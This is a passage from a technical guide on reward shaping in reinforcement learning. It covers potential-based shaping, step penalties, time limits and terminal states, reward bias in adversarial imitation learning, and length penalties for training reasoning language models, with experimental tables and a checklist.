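If c is too large, however, that start becomes far too optimistic. At c = 0.05, the final charge is 5, so an agent that finds the corridor's exit receives 1 − 5 = −4. It then avoids the exit until its other Q-values have fallen as far. The optimal policy is still to leave, but learning it takes much longer. A sensible choice is to keep c/(1 − γ) close to the best possible return, so c ≈ 0.01 here.

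When γ = 1, no step penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because a constant potential gives a shaping term of 0 on every ordinary step. As γ approaches 1, the final penalty for a fixed step penalty c grows without limit.

### Fitting the potential to the task reward and the starting values

A potential guides the search best if a step towards the goal raises that step's Q-value and any other step doesn't. On a first visit, the Q-value rises only if the total reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting Q-value. An ordinary reward of −1 can keep the total below that threshold for every step, even those towards the goal, and the agent then gets no guidance from its first attempts.

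Müller and Kudenko correct this by adding a constant b to all ordinary rewards. To preserve the optimal policy, they do it through the potential, shifting it by b/(γ − 1) in every state except terminal ones. Their rule is

b = (1 − γ) × starting Q-value − ordinary reward

This places an ordinary step exactly on the dividing line, so that only the original potential decides whether its value goes up or down. The price appears on the last step. At γ = 0.95, the rule gives:

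| Ordinary reward | Starting Q-value | b | Shift of the potential | Added on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | +1 | 0.05 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.05 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −20 | +20 |

On a grid with a reward only at the goal, the rule worked well. For each of three starting values, only the matching b led to the optimal policy. With a reward of −1 per step and the matching b, some of the five runs learned very quickly and others did not learn at all. The likely cause is the reward of 20 on the last step. The program also set the potential to 0 when an episode ran out of time, so an agent cut off in some cell received a large reward there and kept going back.

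The rule also gave the right direction for choosing b with deep Q-networks. In the pole-balancing task, where every step earns 1, agents with b at or below 0 learned faster than agents without shaping, while those with b above 0 hardly learned. In Mountain Car, where every step earns −1, b = 1 gave the best policies. But if an episode can end in several ways and it matters which one occurs, giving a large reward for every ending is a serious drawback.

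The size of the potential matters too. If the starting Q-values and ordinary rewards are 0 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, Müller and Kudenko's conditions require every potential to lie between 0 and 1. Otherwise, stepping into the goal from a state with a potential above 1 would give a negative reward, and stepping into a failure state from a state with a potential below 0 would give a positive one.

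Even a well-scaled potential can penalize some steps towards the goal. Suppose a corridor has 200 cells, the potential rises by 0.005 per cell towards the exit, and γ is 0.99. A step towards the exit from a cell with potential Φ earns a shaping reward of 0.99(Φ + 0.005) − Φ, which is negative once Φ exceeds 0.495. In the second half of the corridor, the agent therefore loses reward for walking towards the exit. It loses more for walking away, but it can learn this only after trying both directions.

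Negative potentials have the opposite fault and reward small steps backwards. Müller and Kudenko state that any continuous potential, one that can change by arbitrarily small amounts, has one fault or the other. They reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially. If the new potential is 32 raised to the power of the old one, which runs from 0 to 1, each step to the right through the long corridor multiplies it by 1.017. Discounting multiplies it by 0.99, so each of these steps now earns a positive reward. Increases smaller than about 0.003 on the original scale would still earn a negative reward.

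### An experiment with 160 training runs

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much of this matters in practice. Their agent has to cross a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. In one task, a wall with a single opening blocks the way. In the other, the barrier is a line of lava with a single opening, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The layout changes every episode. The agent receives a reward between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, depending on its speed, and each episode lasts at most 324 steps.

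The agent learned with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts a neural network's policy directly, using γ = 0.99. It had no memory and saw only a square of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells. The guarantee still applies because the shaping terms cancel on every path, regardless of what the agent can see. When an episode ends at the time limit, the terms leave a remainder of at most about 4% of the largest potential.

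Khabibullaev and Dandekar changed only the reward between conditions, ran each condition ten times for 3 million steps, and registered their main comparisons in advance. Two of the potentials were minus the distance to the goal, scaled to be −1 at the start. One used the straight-line distance and the other the shortest path around obstacles. The table shows the success rate averaged over training:

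| Task and view | No shaping | Straight line | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly beat the straight-line one with both view sizes. It also beat no shaping, though with the larger view the difference was only just significant (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential did not beat no shaping in any setting, and it was significantly worse on the wall task with the small view.

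Shaping helped because the unshaped agents couldn't find the opening in the lava, and the shortest-path potential leads straight to it. After about the first 100,000 steps, the unshaped agents seldom died in the lava and mostly ran out of time. In 88% of those timeouts, they hadn't crossed the lava line. In the wall task, the unshaped agents already found the opening, so shaping could add little.

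Khabibullaev and Dandekar also report a 2026 drone study by Zhang and colleagues with a similar result. At 9 metres per second, drones trained with straight-line distance never succeeded, and those trained with shortest-path distance succeeded 43.75% of the time. That study used a plain progress reward, so it supports using shortest-path distance but doesn't test potential-based shaping.

#### The bonus without a charge for retreating

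In a further condition, as in the bicycle example, the agent was rewarded for getting closer to the goal but lost nothing when it moved away. The reward was the increase in the straight-line potential. None of the 20 runs learned either task, and the trained agents moved in loops in almost every episode. Stepping back and forth between two cells takes six actions, including the turns, and can earn a discounted total of about 2.0, while the task reward for reaching the goal never exceeds 1. The agent received the same information about distance as in the straight-line condition, so changing the form of the reward was enough to ruin training.

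#### More deaths early in training

The proper potentials had a cost as well. In the first 500,000 steps on the lava task, the share of training episodes that ended in the lava was:

| View | No shaping | Straight line | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 0.225 | 0.533 | 0.289 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.187 | 0.582 | 0.430 |

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted this. Their potentials are negative everywhere except at the end of the task, so stepping into the lava raises the potential to 0 and gives the agent a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line version gives about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. The agent gets the same total shaping reward whether it dies or succeeds, so the optimal policy still avoids the lava. But an agent that has rarely seen the goal learns from the immediate 0.5.

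Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried lowering the potential of cells next to the lava, but this didn't improve learning or reduce the deaths. It couldn't penalise the fatal step, because the potential must be 0 in the lava, and starting from a lower potential increases the shaping reward for that step. Müller and Kudenko's range of 0 to 1 would turn that reward into a penalty. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested such a potential only on the task without lava, so whether it prevents the deaths is unknown.

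#### Loops that nobody has explained

On the wall task with the small view, three of the ten runs that used the shortest-path potential never learned. Their agents circled until time ran out in almost every episode. All ten unshaped runs succeeded.

A plausible cause of the failed runs is the small reward that a negative potential gives at every step. At a potential of −1, an agent that stands still receives 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 per step. If it stands there forever, the discounted total is 1, the same as the shaping reward for going to the goal, so waiting is no better. In the failed runs, however, episodes that timed out collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

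To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential by 1, so that standing still reduced the agent's reward. Two of ten runs still never learned, and loops were about as common as before, so the reward for standing still can't be the whole explanation. The shift also made the last step into the goal less rewarding, which may have slowed learning.

They suggest two other causes but tested neither. One is that PPO uses a second network to estimate future reward, and under shaping this network has to learn the task's value minus the potential. The potential depends on the whole map, but the network's input covers only 25 of its cells. The other is the program's automatic rescaling of rewards. Both are plausible, and the evidence can't distinguish between them.

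Khabibullaev and Dandekar expected that shaping might help more when the agent sees less, but they detected no such effect. The experiment covers two small grids and one learning method with fixed settings, so the exact numbers won't carry over to other tasks. The evidence that the non-potential bonus fails is stronger, because it failed 20 times out of 20, which is hard to attribute to chance, and the arithmetic predicts this result.

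### Robots and learned potentials

A designer may be unable to calculate a shortest path for a robot but still have another measure of progress, such as how closely the robot tracks a target. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts two ways of using such a measure. A direct reward gives the robot the measure's current value at every step, while a potential-based reward rewards only improvement. A robot that already tracks perfectly therefore receives the full direct reward at each step but almost no potential-based reward. If good tracking is the task itself, it has to stay in the task reward, and the potential can only help the robot reach it.

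The potential can also come from a model. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) gave a small vision language model pairs of camera images and asked it which image was closer to a goal described in a sentence. A second model turned the answers into a score for each image. The potential was this score, scaled to between 0 and 0.9 so that it stayed below the goal reward of 1. Müller and Kudenko tested the method on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or a microwave, with five runs per task.

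The method learned faster than the plain goal reward on five tasks and slightly faster on the other two, where the model's answers were no better than chance. Müller and Kudenko also added the same kind of score directly to the reward, without the potential-based form. This did about as well on two of the five tasks but interfered with learning on the other three, and mistakes in the model's answers could lead the agent to a worse policy.

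The model's answers were often wrong. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%, and on four tasks the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed. To test the effect of these errors, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model's answers with correct ones and reversed a chosen share of them. On the door task, with 20 runs per setting, learning clearly improved at accuracies of 60% and above. Even when every answer was wrong, the agents started slowly but eventually learned the task, whereas a direct reward based on those answers would have rewarded them for staying away from the door.

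Lin and colleagues' change-in-score reward, which needed less tuning than the score itself, is almost potential-based, but Müller and Kudenko point out that it can lead to suboptimal policies.

### Potentials that change during training

Müller and Kudenko's potential improves as more answers arrive, whereas the original theorem assumes a fixed one. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews the extension that Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012. The potential may change at any time, as long as the shaping term is

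F = γΦ_new(next state) − Φ_old(current state)

where Φ_old applies when the agent leaves its current state and Φ_new when it will leave the next one. The timing matters because each potential has to cancel. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent enters a cell while its potential is 6, which adds 5.4 to the return. If the program then raises the potential to 12 before the agent leaves, the next step subtracts 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. The agent has lost 5.4 merely for being in that cell at that moment, and such leftovers can change the ranking of policies.

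When a program stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly, the stored rewards may come from an outdated potential. Müller and Kudenko recalculate all of them each time the potential changes.

A potential doesn't change in this sense just because it depends on more information. In the grid with flags, the potential rises when the agent collects a flag, but its formula stays the same and the number of flags collected is part of the state. Bahrpeyma classes such potentials as fixed, so the original theorem covers them.

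Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't hold when the potential changes during training, because no set of starting Q-values reproduces the effect of such a potential. Results about good starting values are therefore a less reliable guide in this case.

Some methods try to turn any reward into a potential that changes over time. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* reports a proof that one such method doesn't preserve the optimal policy in general. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that the first action of an episode remains optimal under this method, but later ones may not.

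An agent's own value estimates can be used as the potential, since they approach the best possible returns as it learns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a 2025 study by Adamczyk and colleagues in which this improved learning in some environments and worsened it in others. Early in training the estimates are mostly wrong, and using them as the potential gives those errors more influence.

### What the guarantee is worth during training

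With limited training steps, a terrible potential can keep the agent from learning anything, as in the three shortest-path runs that had learned nothing after 3 million steps. Parr argues that such a potential can waste the agent's effort but does limited damage because the optimal policy stays the same, which is true if the agent keeps exploring for as long as it takes. If the agent is a real robot, a doubled rate of early accidents may matter more than the policy it would eventually learn.

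The guarantee helps the designer interpret a failure. If an agent with a correctly implemented potential goes round in circles, the shaping reward hasn't made circling optimal, so a different potential, other settings or more training may solve the problem. With a plain progress bonus, circling may be the best policy for the reward, in which case more training would reinforce it.

Bahrpeyma notes that theory offers much less guidance on when shaping makes a task easier to learn, so a few runs without shaping are worth doing. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's results, the wall task with the small view would have looked like an ordinary difficult problem if they hadn't also done ten runs without shaping, all of which succeeded.

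## Handling terminal states and time limits

When an episode stops, the program has to assign a value to everything that would have come afterwards. This value acts like an extra reward on the last step, so an error in it can change the optimal policy even if the reward is correct at every other step.

### Two endings with the wrong potentials

In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) describes an agent that can step from a state with potential 0 into either of two terminal states. One is worth nothing but has a potential of 1,000, and the other is worth 100 but has a potential of 10.

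| Ending | Task reward | Potential | Reward with shaping | At γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000γ | 990 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ | 109.9 |

The agent prefers the worthless ending A if 1,000γ > 100 + 10γ, which is true for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.101. The discount factors people use in training are almost always higher than that.

The shaping terms cancel in every state that the agent both enters and leaves, but it never leaves the last one. For an episode of N steps,

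shaped return = task return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can influence where and when an episode ends, though not where it starts, so a nonzero potential at the end can change which policy is best. The invariance theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the potential is 0 once the task is over. Grześ sets Φ(s_N), the potential of the final state, to 0, which restores the original rewards of 0 and 100 in the example.

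In earlier work, Grześ suggested setting the whole shaping term to 0 on the last step, which doesn't work. Suppose the agent first passes through an anteroom, and the potentials of 1,000 and 10 belong to the anterooms of A and B. At γ = 0.99, entering A's anteroom gives the agent a bonus of 990. If the last step has no shaping term, the agent keeps this bonus. If the potential at the end is 0 instead, the last step subtracts 1,000, which is 990 when discounted to the start and so cancels the bonus.

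Shaping can also cause problems in a task with only one ending. A potential of 1 at the goal adds an unintended bonus of γ^N to the return of an episode that reaches the goal in N steps. With γ = 1, the bonus would be harmless because every finished episode would receive the same amount.

Many designers use the negative of the distance to the goal as the potential. This is automatically 0 at the goal, but not where the agent crashes. If they instead use a potential that rises from 0 to 1 as the agent approaches the goal, and forget to set it to 0 after a crash, an agent that crashes just short of the goal earns a shaping reward of almost 1 over the episode.

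### Time-outs recorded as endings

A time limit creates a similar problem for a step penalty. If the program records the cut-off as a true ending, the agent is trained as if the penalties stop there, so it can learn to avoid further penalties by continuing until time runs out.

For example, suppose an agent loses 1 per step until it reaches its goal, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 200 steps. Standing still forever is worth −100. But in an episode where the agent stands still throughout, one update in 200 is a cut-off, after which the program assumes a value of 0. As Pardo and colleagues explain, an agent that can't see the clock treats this as a random chance of ending. The value V of standing still then settles where

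V = −1 + (199/200) × 0.99 × V

which gives −66.9. Walking straight to a goal 120 steps away is worth −70.1, so the agent stands still, even though it has plenty of time to get there. Making the penalty smaller doesn't help, because both numbers shrink in proportion.

With a survival reward, the error is in the opposite direction. At +1 per step, a state worth 100 appears to be worth 66.9, so the agent undervalues staying alive.

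Pardo and colleagues tested a step penalty of 1 on a grid with a 200-step limit, using Q-learning with a memory of past steps. (Their text says there was no discounting, but a caption gives γ = 0.99.) When the program treated time-outs as endings, learning was much worse with larger memories. When it instead used the estimated value of the last state to account for later rewards, the agent learned much faster and memory size hardly mattered. They explain that an agent times out in different places as its behaviour changes, so old time-outs in a large memory become misleading.

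### Carrying on from the last state

When a time limit exists only for training, the program should keep the estimated value of the last state, which researchers call bootstrapping.

Pardo and colleagues combined PPO with bootstrapping from the last state of a time-limited episode to train a simulated one-legged hopper. Although training episodes lasted only 200 steps, the agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. They also built a task in which a ball has to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than standard PPO.

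The program needs the right last state, however. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, point out that robot simulators often reset automatically and return the first state of the next episode. A program that uses this state takes its value from the wrong place. Their solution is to store the state from just before the reset, along with two markers: d is 1 if the episode stopped for any reason, and b is 1 if it stopped because of the time limit. The program then multiplies the next state's value by b + 1 − d:

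| What happened | d | b | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary step | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| failure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| time-out | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Soft Actor-Critic reuses old experience many times, so the state is stored instead of its estimated value, which would soon be out of date. With this correction and several other changes, Soft Actor-Critic matched PPO on seven types of legged robot, using rewards designed for PPO.

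A third kind of boundary occurs when a program collects experience in batches and a batch ends in the middle of an episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for these calculations, uses a value of zero after a true ending and an estimated value after a time-out or the end of a batch, but it doesn't treat the end of a batch as the end of an episode.

Bootstrapping depends on value estimates, which are poor early in training. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids relying on them by letting episodes run past the nominal limit until the missing rewards are too small to matter. If no reward exceeds r_max, the discounted rewards still missing after x extra steps total at most r_max · γ^x/(1 − γ). With a maximum reward of 1, meeting a tolerance of 1 takes 459 extra steps at γ = 0.99 and about 6,900 at γ = 0.999, so this method is practical only when steps take little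 time and compute.

### Showing the agent the clock

When the deadline is part of the task, the agent needs to see the remaining time. Pardo and colleagues compare ways of handling time limits on a small grid with two goals, one worth 50 and the other 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, standing still gives 0, and episodes last three steps.

| Treatment of the time limit | What the agent learns |
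|---|---|
| an ending, with no clock | go to the nearest goal, even if there isn't enough time |
| an ending, with a clock | go to the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stand still |
| carry on from the last state | always go to the goal worth 50 |

The second policy is right for a three-step task, and the third is right for a task without a deadline. The first, which is right for neither, arises because the agent sometimes updates a cell from its neighbour's value and sometimes from a cut-off, so cells too far from a goal to reach it in time still gain some of its value.

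A clock also lets the agent take more risks as time runs out. In another of their tasks, a driver behind a slow queue has to reach an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of gaining a place, while overtaking has an 80% chance of gaining one and a 10% chance of causing a crash. The agent with a clock learned to decide whether to overtake based on its position and the remaining time, while agents without one learned various fixed strategies.

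On standard simulated robots, PPO often learned better with a clock, especially with γ = 1, where agents without one often failed badly. But the hopper with a clock also learned to throw itself forward just before the deadline, because falling no longer mattered. A robot that has to keep going can't use that strategy, though it would make sense in a race, so a designer shouldn't add a clock merely because the simulator has a time limit.

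### Charging for the reset

Vasan and colleagues treat a time-out as a delay within the same episode. If a robot arm runs out of time, it moves to a new starting position but keeps the same target, and the episode continues with a penalty of −1 per step. Since resetting a real robot takes time, they also apply this penalty for the steps the reset would have taken.

In their example, the limit is 100 steps and each reset costs 20. An agent that times out three times and then reaches the target in 25 steps has a return of

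3 × (−100) + 3 × (−20) − 25 = −385

If the log instead recorded four separate episodes, their average return would be −81.25, which would make the agent look almost five times as fast as it was.

This method removes the time limit from the task, so a designer can change the limit to help the agent explore without changing what counts as a good policy.

If the reset is part of the task, the update at a time-out should use the value of the new starting state minus a penalty for the reset. Pardo and colleagues instead use the value of the state where the agent stopped, because in their tasks the reset is only a training device. Without the penalty, an agent stuck in a bad state might learn to wait for the reset to return it to the start.

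### Does the potential have to be zero at a time-out?

According to Grześ, the potential must be 0 wherever an episode ends, including when it reaches a fixed step limit. The same state can have a potential of 0 when an episode ends there and its ordinary potential when the agent passes through. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* states the same rule for episodes of any length. However, Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to 0 only at the goal and in the lava, and keep the ordinary potential when an episode times out.

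These rules assume different values for the last state. Grześ gives it a value of 0, so nothing cancels its potential. If the learner instead uses an estimated value for that state, the estimate already includes the shaping and approaches V − Φ, where V is the state's value without shaping and Φ is its potential. The −Φ cancels the last state's potential, so the program has to keep the ordinary potential there.

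| Value of the last state at a time-out | Correct potential there | Error in the return if the program uses the other one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +γ^T Φ(last state) |
| estimated | the ordinary potential | −γ^T Φ(last state) |

In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiment, the leftover shaping reward is small only when discounted back to the start of the episode. Ten steps before the cut-off, it is 90% of the last state's potential, so an agent that learns from those steps could still be misled.

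In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) deliberately keep a non-zero potential at the end of an episode. Under Grześ's rule, all episodes that begin in the same state and miss the goal have the same return, however close the agent came. Keeping the potential gives more credit to attempts that got closer, but it can change the optimal policy.

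They solve this by training two learners on the same experience. The first receives the shaped reward and chooses the actions. The second receives only the task reward and provides the final policy. They prove that the second learner still reaches an optimal policy if the method can learn from actions chosen by another policy and the first learner keeps trying every action. Standard PPO can't be used this way because it doesn't meet the first condition.

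### Rewards learned from demonstrations

In imitation learning, the designer provides expert demonstrations instead of a reward. A common approach is to train a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the agent. The program then turns D into a reward that is higher when the agent behaves like the expert.

Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. If the program also gives every ending a value of 0, the first formula works like a survival reward and the second like a step penalty, regardless of what the demonstrations show.

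*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this by replacing the discriminator with a constant D = 0.5. The agent saw no demonstrations and received the same positive reward for every step. On the simulated hopper it still scored about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and higher than the score of an agent that copied the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned to imitate the expert.

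They also give an example where the positive formula fails. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the agent goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before reaching the goal. A fully trained discriminator would give rewards of about 0.30 for moving from 1 to 2, 0 for moving back, and 0.48 for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.77 and the detour returns 1.06.

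To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues continue each finished episode in an imaginary "absorbing state" and let the discriminator learn a reward for being there. If the expert finishes quickly, its demonstrations contain this state, so finishing can earn a reward too. On two tasks with a simulated robot arm, their method learned quickly with the absorbing state, while the positive formula without it failed completely, despite 600 human demonstrations.

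*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) confirmed the effect in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. Without an absorbing state, the positive formula did much better than the others on five tasks where good behaviour makes episodes longer. Adding an absorbing state removed this advantage. *LS-IQ* (2023) also found that a related method failed to reach the goal consistently because it handled the value of absorbing states incorrectly.

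#### More than one way to end

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, object that a single absorbing state doesn't distinguish success from failure. They compared several rewards on small grids. The empty room has one exit, the door task ends when the agent opens any of four doors, though only the red one counts, and the lava task ends at the goal or in the lava. The table shows success rates:

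| Reward | Empty room | Four doors | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| always negative | 100% | 93% | 85% |
| constant negative, no demonstrations | 100% | 38% | 65% |
| learned absorbing state | 100% | 26% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | 100% | 97% | 97% |

A constant penalty was enough for the agent to solve the empty room without demonstrations, because only success stopped the penalty. With four doors, the agent mostly learned to open the nearest one.

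The reward that can be positive or negative did best, but Jena and colleagues ran each setting only three times and used their own version of Kostrikov's method. A separate absorbing state for each kind of ending might also have helped, but they didn't test this.

Kostrikov and colleagues warned that even rewards that can be positive or negative can be biased. Early in training, the discriminator easily identifies the agent's clumsy steps, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode.

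*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann et al., 2025) describes this problem with simulated drivers, whose episodes end when they crash or leave the road. An earlier version of the method added 5 to every reward, which is equivalent to a penalty of 95 for ending the episode at its discount factor of 0.95. But a better discriminator gives lower rewards, so adding 5 then discourages crashing less. The newer version therefore adjusts the added amount during training to keep the average reward at a chosen target.

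For the earlier model, this reduced the vehicle collision rate from 1.38% to 0.70% on one set of traffic recordings and from 1.09% to 0.67% on another. Konstantinidis and colleagues say the added constant leaves the best behaviour unchanged as far as the discriminator is concerned. The same can't be true of the full reward when episodes vary in length. In their own tests, raising the target made the drivers safer, but beyond a certain point the drivers' positions matched the real traffic less closely.

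*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes the opposite correction for robot arms whose episodes end on success. The correction subtracts the largest possible reward from each step's reward, which makes every reward negative and gives the robot an incentive to finish. This is reasonable if episodes can end only in success, but it would be dangerous for the simulated drivers.

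### Mismatched discount factors and rescaled rewards

Even with the right potential at the end, the shaping terms cancel only if they use the learner's discount factor. If the shaping term uses γ_s and the learner uses γ, every step has an extra reward of

(γ_s − γ) × Φ(next state)

The shaping term and the learner can end up with different discount factors if a designer raises the learner's and forgets the copy in the environment's code. Suppose the potential is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, the shaping term still uses 0.99, and the learner now uses 0.999. An agent that stands still at the start earns 0.01 per step, for a discounted total of 10 over an endless episode. Walking 20 steps to a goal worth 1 returns about 2, so the optimal policy is to stand still.

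Summing shaped rewards without discounting causes the same confusion in a training log. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that an agent that stays at a potential of −1 for all 324 steps collects 3.24 from this effect, while a successful 20-step episode collects about 0.1. The logged total can therefore be higher for failure even when the discounted return correctly favours success.

Many programs also automatically divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread. The potentials still cancel if the divisor is fixed. But if it doubles between the agent's arrival in a state and its departure, the program subtracts only half as much potential as it added. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that such rescaling made the cancellation only approximate in their experiments.

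Clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range, is worse. On Klassen's four-cell path, the shaping terms were 2.7, 2.4, 2.1 and −9. Clipped to between −1 and 1, they become 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the agent keeps most of the bonus that the last term should have cancelled. Subtracting the average reward is also risky because it adds a step penalty or a survival reward.

### A checklist for the last step

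1. Record true endings and time-outs separately, and don't treat the end of a batch as either.
2. After a true ending, use a value of 0 and a potential of 0, for failures as well as successes.
3. After a training time-out, carry on from the estimated value of the last state and keep its ordinary potential.
4. If the deadline is real, treat it as an ending and show the agent the remaining time.
5. Take the last state from before the automatic reset, for both the value and the potential.
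6. If resets take time in the real task, charge for them and count the whole attempt as one episode.
7. Read the discount factor for the shaping term and the learner from the same setting.
8. Rescale rewards by a fixed number if possible, and don't clip them or subtract their average.
9. If the reward is learned, train once with a constant reward of the same sign. If the agent does almost as well, the demonstrations are contributing little.
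10. Run a few short episodes with the task reward set to 0 and add up the discounted shaping terms. Every episode that truly ends should give exactly −Φ(first state).

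## Setting length and turn penalties when training language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning has made these models much better at mathematics and programming, where they write out their reasoning before they answer, but it also tends to make the reasoning longer. Every token takes time and computing power, so trainers often lower the reward for long answers.

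Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, treat generating an answer as an ordinary reinforcement learning task. The state is the text so far, each token is an action, and the episode ends when the model writes a special end token. A checking program gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without discounting, the usual choice, the expected return is the model's accuracy. A penalty of c per token lowers that return by c times the average answer length, so it is a step penalty with γ = 1. A penalty per reasoning step, or per call to a tool such as a search engine, works the same way.

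Unlike the agent in the corridor, a language model always has an exit within reach, because it can write the end token at any moment. An attempt of L tokens that is right with probability p returns p − cL, and giving up at once returns almost exactly 0. Giving up is therefore optimal once c exceeds about p/L. For an attempt of 3,000 tokens, the limits are:

| Chance of a right answer | Giving up is optimal once c exceeds |
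|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0003 |
| 50% | 0.00017 |
| 10% | 0.000033 |
| 1% | 0.0000033 |

A penalty that is harmless on easy questions can stop the model from trying to solve hard ones. The model may then guess rather than give no answer, because a quick guess takes only a few more tokens and is sometimes right.

### Four ways to charge for length

Suppose the model can answer a question with either a 3,000-token attempt that is right 90% of the time or a 1,000-token attempt that is right 80% of the time, and the designer wants the longer one.

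#### A flat penalty per token

The simplest reward is

(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − c × length

The long attempt returns 0.9 − 3,000c and the short one returns 0.8 − 1,000c. As with the robot's two routes, dividing the difference in accuracy by the difference in length gives the limit on c, which is 0.1/2,000 = 0.00005. If c is above this limit, the short attempt is optimal. On a question that the model gets right only 10% of the time, giving up becomes optimal at a lower value of c, 0.000033.

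*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) uses a flat penalty to make a model write answers of a requested length. The prompt specifies a number of tokens, and the model loses 0.0003 for each token above or below it. In the example, the short attempt is optimal if the requested length is less than about 1,830 tokens. If the requested length is more than the model needs, each extra token up to that length raises the reward by 0.0003, which rewards padding. Aggarwal and Welleck accept this because they want the model to match the requested length even when fewer tokens would do.

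#### A penalty only above a limit

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves answers of up to 16,384 tokens alone. Beyond that, the penalty is

(length − 16,384)/4,096

until it reaches 1 at 20,480 tokens, where the program cuts the answer off. Neither attempt in the example comes near the limit, so the long one stays optimal. *DAPO* gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which makes ten percentage points of accuracy worth 0.2. The short attempt would become optimal only if the long one took more than 16,384 + 0.2 × 4,096 ≈ 17,200 tokens.

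A gradual penalty also reduces a time-limit problem. By default, training programs score an answer cut off at the length limit as a failure, even if its reasoning was sound. When *DAPO* left such answers out of the updates, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 36%. Adding the gradual penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%. *DAPO* added its changes one after another, so each gain may depend on the order.

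#### A penalty relative to other right answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compare each right answer with the model's other right answers to the same question. The reward for a wrong answer is 0, and for a right one it is

1 − α × σ((length − average length)/standard deviation)

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the penalty never exceeds α. If α is below 1, every right answer receives a higher reward than any wrong one.

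If the model currently makes both attempts equally often, σ is about 0.72 for the long answers and about 0.26 for the short ones, and the short attempt is optimal once α exceeds about 0.23. For other mixtures, that threshold is between about 0.19 and 0.23.

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps hard questions, which need long answers, from being penalized more than easy ones. But the penalty then no longer depends on the actual number of tokens. If the attempts took 1,010 and 1,000 tokens, the limits on α would be the same, and the model would lose ten points of accuracy to save ten tokens.

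Arora and Zanette prove that their reward preserves accuracy in an idealised case where the model can learn to answer every question correctly. That case involves no trade-off between accuracy and length, so the proof doesn't cover a model that can succeed at most 90% of the time.

#### A flat penalty on right answers only

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the simplest reward of this kind: 1 − c × length for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The long attempt now returns 0.9 × (1 − 3,000c) and the short one 0.8 × (1 − 1,000c), so the long attempt scores higher only if c is below 0.1/1,900 ≈ 0.000053, which is almost the same limit as with the flat penalty.

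The two penalties differ most clearly on hard questions. At c = 0.00005, a 3,000-token attempt that succeeds 10% of the time returns an average of −0.05 under the flat penalty, which is worse than giving up. If the penalty applies only to right answers, the same attempt returns 0.085. Trying then earns more than giving up, as long as right answers stay below 20,000 tokens, where their reward would reach 0. However, this penalty does nothing to limit the length of wrong answers.

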